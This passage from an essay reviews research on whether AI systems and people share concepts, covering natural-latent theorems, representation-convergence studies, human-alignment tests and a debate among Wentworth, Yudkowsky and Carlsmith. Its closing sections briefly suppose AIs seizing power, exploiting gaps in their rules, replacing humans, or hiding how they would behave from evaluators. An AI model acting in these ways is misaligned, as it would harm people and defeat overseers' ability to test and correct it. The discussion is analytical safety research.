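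For latent variables it can fail completely. Suppose someone starts out thinking it nine times as likely that size and colour are the real factors behind the four animals as that size and matching are. Both theories give each new animal a probability of 1/4, so each observation multiplies the odds by

(1/4) / (1/4) = 1.

After a million animals, the odds are still nine to one.

Having to make more kinds of prediction doesn't necessarily force learners to share the same concepts. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studies learners that face many tasks, all of which depend on the same few combinations of the measurements. If the tasks are varied enough, two learners that make identical predictions on every task must agree on the space that these combinations span, but they can still choose different axes within it. For example, if every question about mangoes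 depended on colour and softness, one learner could use those two properties as its axes and another could use their sum and difference.

Wentworth's claim is therefore most convincing for natural latents. Once two learners agree on the probabilities of the same parts, their mediators both contain the natural latent, whatever priors they started with. But the theorem assumes that agreement, and with many features the learners may need an enormous amount of data to reach it. The theorem is also of little use for the four animals, because size and colour are already independent. If they are the parts, the only natural latent is a constant, and the learners can still use either colour or matching.

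### Partial agreement

How closely two learners' concepts match depends on how strong the assumptions are. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that learners can recover every concept in a layered arrangement of discrete concepts, apart from the names of each concept's values. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer fully determines the one above, that no two concepts have exactly the same connections, and that no concept could be split further without breaking the other rules. The first assumption is demanding because real observations seldom determine a hidden variable with certainty.

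In 2026 Eisenstat described weaker forms of agreement that might apply more widely. If two learners each have a nearly perfect condensation, and each latent variable bears on a clearly different set of observations from the others, their concepts should pair off one to one. Many familiar concepts aren't clearly separate. In a picture of a tree, one latent variable might give the position of the whole tree and another the position of a large branch, but seeing the branch also helps locate the tree. Without clear separation, we can expect only that a few of one learner's concepts will together determine each of the other's.

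His simplest example is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly moves one step left or right with equal probability. The walker's position at any step is a mediator, because once we know it, knowing earlier positions doesn't help us predict later ones. One learner might summarize a walk of 1,000 steps by dividing it at step 500, and another by dividing it at step 520. If we know the position at step 500, the position at step 520 has a standard deviation of about 4.5 steps, compared with about 23 if we know only where the walk began. If both learners keep dividing the walk in this way, each position one learner records will lie between nearby positions recorded by the other. They could translate fairly well by combining several of each other's concepts, but matching their concepts one to one would often be wrong.

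## Comparing an AI's categories with people's

The theorems about shared concepts establish what two learners must have in common under certain conditions, but not whether a person and a language model meet those conditions. Researchers have tried to find out by measuring. Some compare networks with each other, because if very different networks learn the same representation, the world may determine it. Others compare networks directly with people.

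### Agreement about neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a true reality behind the shadows that people see. The proposal resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but concerns whole representations instead of single concepts.

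To test it, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They listed each picture's k nearest neighbours in the vision model's embeddings and its caption's k nearest neighbours in the language model's. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated lists drawn from n things score about k/(n − 1).

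We can try this on the nine animals by comparing centimetres with a logarithmic scale. With two neighbours each, the score is 0.94. The only difference is that the 3 cm animal's second neighbour is the 1 cm animal in centimetres and the 6 cm animal on the log scale. But limiting the step between neighbours can produce three groups in centimetres and never does on the log scale. If we instead move the three long animals to 100, 101 and 102 cm, the score is 1. The score can therefore be high even when the groupings differ or the distances are very different.

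Huh and colleagues measured how well language models agreed with vision models by comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, well above the chance level of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1, and they left open whether this counts as strong agreement. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

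Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and larger networks are more likely to find the best one. But networks can give the same answers and still represent things differently inside, as the learners who used colour and "matching" did. Huh and colleagues therefore also suggest that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions and that this bias grows with size, so large networks should settle on a smaller set of solutions.

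The experiments with random networks support the first part of this, at least for standard designs. But Teney's work showed that the bias towards simplicity depends on components such as ReLU, and most of these networks use ReLU or something close to it. The networks may be converging partly because engineers gave them similar priors. The simplest solution for such a network also need not be the simplest for a person. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like systems and that the available hardware favours some designs.

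They also prove a result about an idealized world where each event has exactly one picture and one description. A contrastive learner there treats observations that occur close together in time as related. Under mild conditions, the best embeddings satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ) + constant.

The fraction is Yudkowsky's measure of unusually high density, applied to observations instead of properties. A picture and its description have the same probabilities in this world, so learners that see only pictures arrive at the same similarities as learners that see only text.

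Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so many pictures fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues expect the amount of information that pictures and captions share to limit agreement. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised agreement.

### Larger networks and larger samples

Some similarity measures rise with the size of a network even when there is no real similarity to detect. Measures that compare all the distances at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), tend to increase with the number of dimensions in the embeddings relative to the number of examples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. The best of 1,000 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 100, so deeper networks tend to score higher because they have more layers to compare.

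Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that most pictures had the wrong one, and recalculating the best match many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected version of a score s is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.3 becomes 0.125 if τ is 0.2.

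Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to small distances showed no agreement after correction. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how near they are.

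Even this depends on the size of the sample. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and two models may pick the same picture from such a small sample only because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with many more pictures and captions.

| Pictures and captions available | Score with ten neighbours | Score with one neighbour |
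|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so the fall in agreement between pictures and text isn't just due to a harder test. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in a language model may be a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% as neighbours whatever the size of the collection, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable.

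They also tested captions of up to 500 words to see whether longer descriptions would close the gap. The improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, vision and language models agreed 51–58% as well as two vision models did when ranking all pairs of pictures by similarity.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but organize the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Within single categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models. For the averages of whole categories, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar vision models. Relative to agreement between vision models, then, vision and language models agree about as well on details within a category as on relations between categories.

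Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia sample and found that recent gains on reasoning tests no longer brought more agreement with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. Among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

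With good captions, vision and language models scored above 0.3, a substantial match for networks that never trained together. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 and ten neighbours, so their results concern the coarse level and leave the objection from larger collections unresolved.

### What the networks share

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares minimum spanning trees, which link all the points with the shortest possible total length. Single linkage joins groups along these links, shortest first, so two representations with the same tree and the same order of link lengths have the same cluster tree. For the study's vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links connect an item to its nearest neighbour. The models' trees thus overlap less in the longer links that join small clusters into large ones. However, six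 of the eight links between the nine animals also connect nearest neighbours, so we should expect a high percentage.

Similarity between two networks' representations doesn't show whether the networks use them in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this using the direction in a network's activity that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. The directions for different words in vision and language models mostly match after a single rotation. The researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a vision–language model's representation of one region of a picture. The vision–language model then changed its description of that region. This is stronger evidence of a shared concept than a correlation, because the transferred direction had the expected effect.

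Measures of similarity can't determine exactly what a concept covers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something in a network responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, does it represent horses, or "horses or cows on dark nights"? Similarly, two networks trained before 2100 could agree on every emerald while one represented green and the other grue. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear which representation the networks are converging on.

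The shared training material may also explain much of the agreement. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording. Networks that learn from such material could all converge on people's way of dividing the world, even if other ways would work just as well for prediction.

### Which one doesn't belong?

Two networks can agree with each other and both differ from people. Researchers often compare networks with people using the odd-one-out test, in which a person sees three things and picks the one that belongs least. This is the same as choosing the most similar pair, so researchers can find which two of a network's embeddings are closest and take the third item as its answer. Random guessing is right a third of the time.

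The odd-one-out test is easy for people because they don't have to name a category or rate similarity on a scale. But the answer still depends on how they compare the items. Among animals of 2, 8 and 20 cm, the 20 cm animal is the odd one out if they compare sizes by difference, and the 2 cm animal is if they compare by ratio.

Random triplets also mostly test broad distinctions. If the objects fall into 30 equally large categories, about 90% of triplets contain objects from three different categories, and only about one in 900 has all three from the same category. A network could do well overall and still miss most distinctions within categories.

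Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested different levels of abstraction separately in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They compared networks' answers with the majority answer of a group of people, then trained the networks further on simulated human judgments. To produce these judgments, they adjusted one network to imitate people's real odd-one-out choices, then used it to judge a much larger set of photographs. The adjusted network correctly predicted 61.7% of people's choices. The best possible figure was about 66.7%, since people disagree.

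| Type of triplet | Networks before further training | Networks after it | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Networks can score higher than people agree with each other because they are compared with the majority, which individual people often depart from.

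The original networks did best at the middle of the cluster tree, where people have ordinary words such as "dog". The highest scores there came partly from networks trained on category labels, so those scores aren't evidence that a learner would find the categories without labels. Near the top of the tree, some networks did barely better than guessing. One placed lizards close to certain plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

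After the further training, the networks placed lizards closer to other animals and were more often uncertain about the triplets that took people longest. Networks that had learned in different ways also became much more similar to each other. Their earlier differences are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which good networks should reach the same similarities on their own.

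Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images, did about as well as or slightly better than the best of the original vision models, but worse than the retrained ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test models from 2026.

### Object concepts in language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about 1,854 objects from language models, some of which could also process images. They summarized the judgments with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret. The objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgments. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in several brain areas, including ones that respond to faces, bodies and places.

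The result shows that learning from text and images can produce a broadly human arrangement of common objects, but it doesn't show that the details match. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the judgments would have covered fewer than one in 200 even if no triplet had been repeated and all the judgments had come from a single model. Du and colleagues also say that the models' representations are not identical to human ones.

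Language models seem to differ more from people on concepts that depend on the senses or the body. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that concepts derived from a language model differed from people's judgments on some visual dimensions. When researchers compared ratings of about 4,400 words, language models' ratings resembled people's less on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, and hardly at all on movement features. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features.

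A model's apparent concepts can also change with the type of question. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), researchers asked people and models for lists of features, odd-one-out choices and direct ratings of similarity. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each kind of model answer explained.

| Model's task | People's feature lists | People's odd-one-out choices | People's similarity ratings |
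|---|---|---|---|
| Checking lists of features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Odd-one-out choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Similarity ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

A researcher who used only similarity ratings would have concluded that the model's concepts were quite unlike people's, and one who used only feature lists would have concluded the opposite. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so these percentages may no longer hold. But a match on one task is still weak evidence of a match on one that hasn't been tested.

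### Boundaries without typical members

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, they consider a robin a more typical bird than an ostrich. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models for this pattern, using classic experiments from the 1970s that covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. They used K-means to sort the models' embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories.

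On a scale where 0 means a chance match with people's categories and 1 means identical groups, embeddings of isolated words averaged about 0.45, and embeddings from each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. These scores show a clear but far from complete match. The embeddings' correlations with people's typicality ratings were mostly below 0.2.

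A learner can group most birds together without treating robins as the best examples. In a prototype model, the most typical member is near the centre of the cluster, but the centre depends on which features the learner uses and how much weight it gives each one. For instance, how often a word appears in text may affect its embedding without affecting how typical people consider the thing it names.

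Shani and colleagues also claim that language models compress more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping by

complexity + β · distortion,

where lower is better. Complexity is the same measure as for colour words, distortion is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group, and β sets how much distortion counts. The models' groupings scored better than human categories, which Shani and colleagues take as a sign that people keep apparently inefficient categories because they preserve more meaning.

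K-means chooses groups to minimize distortion, so it has a built-in advantage over human categories when both are judged by distances between a model's embeddings. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that human colour vocabularies are close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, but they measured accuracy by what a listener learns about a colour that people see. Shani and colleagues may find human categories inefficient mainly because embedding distances leave out what people use the categories for.

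### Extracting concepts from a network

Researchers can also look for concepts inside a network, often with a sparse autoencoder. For each input, the activity in one layer of the network is a list of numbers. The autoencoder learns a set of directions and is trained to approximate each list accurately as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Researchers then check which inputs activate each direction and name it after what those inputs have in common, such as "dogs".

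The preference for few directions is a prior, and it can affect which concepts the researchers find. Suppose one layer represents our four animals by two numbers, one for size and one for colour, each either −1 or 1. A dictionary with directions for "small", "large", "pale" and "dark" uses two directions to describe each animal. Another dictionary has a direction for each combination, such as "small and pale", and uses only one. Both have four directions and describe the activity exactly. A method that favours short sums will therefore produce the second dictionary, which has four kinds of animal and no concept of size, although the network stores size as a separate number.

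*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires, 2026) treats the task as identifying a generative model of how hidden concepts produce a network's activity. This raises the same problem that Locatello and colleagues found with hidden factors in images. Squires proves a general theorem that makes it easier to check whether a method's assumptions single out one answer. This matters most when people use the extracted concepts to steer a network or remove some of its knowledge.

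*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most recent methods for comparing representations also assume that a hidden process generates the observations and that the network has learned to reverse it. Dictionary methods add the assumption that few concepts are active at once, which the paper describes as more realistic. That may be true, but finding sparse concepts with a method designed to find them doesn't confirm it.

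### Typical cases and rare ones

An average score can hide the disagreements that matter. Suppose 98% of the cases an AI classifies are typical, and it agrees with people on 99% of those but on only half of the atypical ones. It then agrees with people on 98% of cases overall.

Almost any learner that observes the same features as people should agree with them on typical cases, because these fall in dense clusters where the category is clear. In sparse regions, the classification depends on the learner's prior, as it did for the 13 cm animal. Agreement on common objects is therefore weak evidence that an AI and a person would extend a category to less typical cases in the same way.

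Muttenthaler and colleagues come closest to testing this with ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier. Training on simulated human judgments improved accuracy for every network they tested, by up to 9.5 percentage points. It also helped when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. Human judgments therefore contain useful information about unusual cases that the networks hadn't learned from their original data. But the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because networks get them wrong, so they can show where networks differ from people but not how often.

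An AI that searches for good options may encounter rare cases more often than an AI that only classifies what it is given. If one option in 3,000 falls in a region where the AI's categories differ from people's, a search through a million options will include about 330 such options. An AI that picks the highest-scoring option may well pick one of these, since some of them score highly only by the AI's own categories.

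### Equally good alien concepts

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks the world largely determines which abstractions are good. In a discussion with Donald Hobson, he pointed out that networks trained on photographs develop detectors for edges, curves and colours that people can recognize. The networks' high-level concepts are stranger, but Shah considers them bad concepts that persist because the networks only have to do well on a narrow set of pictures. If there are better concepts that people don't have, he expects this is because people have too little data or computing power, and that an AI with the same limits would lack those concepts too.

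Hobson answered that a learner could change the boundaries of a concept and get an equally good one. For example, a version of "bird" might leave out ostriches and include the platypus. He also noted that if there were clusters as useful as "tree" that human minds can't grasp, people wouldn't know about them.

The altered "bird" is hard to rule out by prediction. If it differs from the ordinary concept for one animal in 10,000, then someone who knows whether an animal is a bird has at most about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether it fits the altered version. A theorem about natural latents that allows an error of 0.01 bits can't exclude it.

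A simplicity prior excludes the category "birds, except ostriches, plus the platypus" only in some description languages. That description is longer than "birds", but in a language with words for bills, eggs and weight, "has a bill, lays eggs and weighs less than 50 kilograms" is fairly short, and it also includes the platypus and leaves out the ostrich. Hobson's point is therefore strong for the edges of concepts but much weaker for their centres, where a change would affect many animals and make predictions noticeably worse.

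Hobson also proposed a test. If networks' strange concepts are just bad, then people with less knowledge, such as small children, should have similar ones, and learners should lie on a single scale from worse to better. If networks instead have different concepts at the same level of ability, there is more than one good set. The results from Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that a single scale is too simple. Image classifiers did about as well as people at category boundaries, yet one of them chose the human majority's answer for only 36% of the triplets from broadly different categories. (They didn't compare the networks with children.)

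Other results from the same study favour Shah. Making the networks more human-like also improved their performance in 32 of 40 tests where they had to learn each category from a single example. We wouldn't expect such a general improvement if their original concepts had been different but equally good. However, people chose the categories in those tests, so the tests couldn't have revealed the advantages of good alien concepts.

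### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) describes what would follow if the natural abstraction hypothesis were badly wrong. Human concepts would have no faithful translation into a powerful AI's terms. Developers couldn't give the AI human values or make it reliably follow instructions as intended, because it couldn't represent either the values or the intended meaning. Even an AI with the goal of keeping humans around would have its own concept of a human, and might replace people with something that fits that concept and takes fewer resources. Tools for reading the AI's internal workings would give only rough correlations.

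Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AIs will have alien concepts where it matters. In that case, he thinks it would be reasonable to put the chance of catastrophe at 99%. If natural abstraction holds, most technical approaches to alignment become possible again.

He calls this version oversimplified. More realistically, a translation would exist, but it would be very long in the AI's own terms, and developers would have to specify it very precisely. The human concept would have a long description for the AI even if it has a short one for people. In the experiment with rotated directions, one rotation worked for many words, which is evidence against this for the names of visible objects in current models. It is weaker evidence about concepts such as harm or consent, or about an AI that has learned far more than people have written down.

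In a reply in the comments, Yudkowsky says he expects an AI to share some human concepts for predicting the natural world, perhaps including electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts to do with action, and much less on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own mind. One of his examples is "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand, so a learner that looks only at the things themselves will find no cluster of easy ones. He considers human values heavily reflective, and also corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

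Another commenter objected that human values affect what people do, so any AI that predicts people well must represent those values. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI wouldn't have such concepts at all. If we include people's behaviour among the features, the things people value form a cluster, just as Jones's "Spargs" did once we included what he took home. The commenter accepted that an AI could represent human values accurately without sharing them. Yudkowsky separately worries that current training methods can't reliably make an AI pursue a chosen goal, even when it has a suitable concept.

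The measurements give his view some support. People and language models agreed least on features related to movement, which fits his expectation about action. But most of the studies used objects such as birds, furniture and vehicles, where he already expects good agreement, so we can't use them to judge who is right about values.

### How human-like an AI has to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argued in a December 2025 talk that even if AIs turn out somewhat alien, that alone doesn't imply disaster. An alien concept is one that gives strange results for some unusual inputs. To conclude that catastrophe would follow, we also need to show that the strange results occur for the inputs that matter and that they are harmful in a particular way, such as leading the AI to seize power.

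He draws an analogy to image classifiers. Someone can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The same classifier may still work well on most new photographs.

Carlsmith thinks the stricter standard comes from imagining an AI with unlimited power that reshapes the world to fit its values, which would magnify any error in them. He thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely. If such an AI refuses to do anything dishonest, its concept of honesty can differ slightly from a person's, as two people's concepts do, and it will still refuse nearly all the same actions. An AI that looked for the most honest action possible would depend much more on the exact boundary of its concept.

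This argument fits the difference between typical and rare cases. A small mismatch at the edge of a category does little harm while the AI deals with ordinary cases, but much more when something pushes the AI towards the edge. Carlsmith accepts that intense search can push it there. An AI with long-term goals might look for actions that its rules don't quite forbid, so the rules would have to cover those actions too.

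Carlsmith also points out that today's models learn human concepts of good and bad behaviour from a huge amount of human writing. The studies of language models partly support this, although they show that the match varies with the subject and the task. He would investigate the remaining question through experiments in which developers train an AI in one way and see how it behaves in new situations. These can include rare cases that someone thinks of in advance. He concedes that the experiments would become unreliable if an AI were deliberately hiding how it would behave later.
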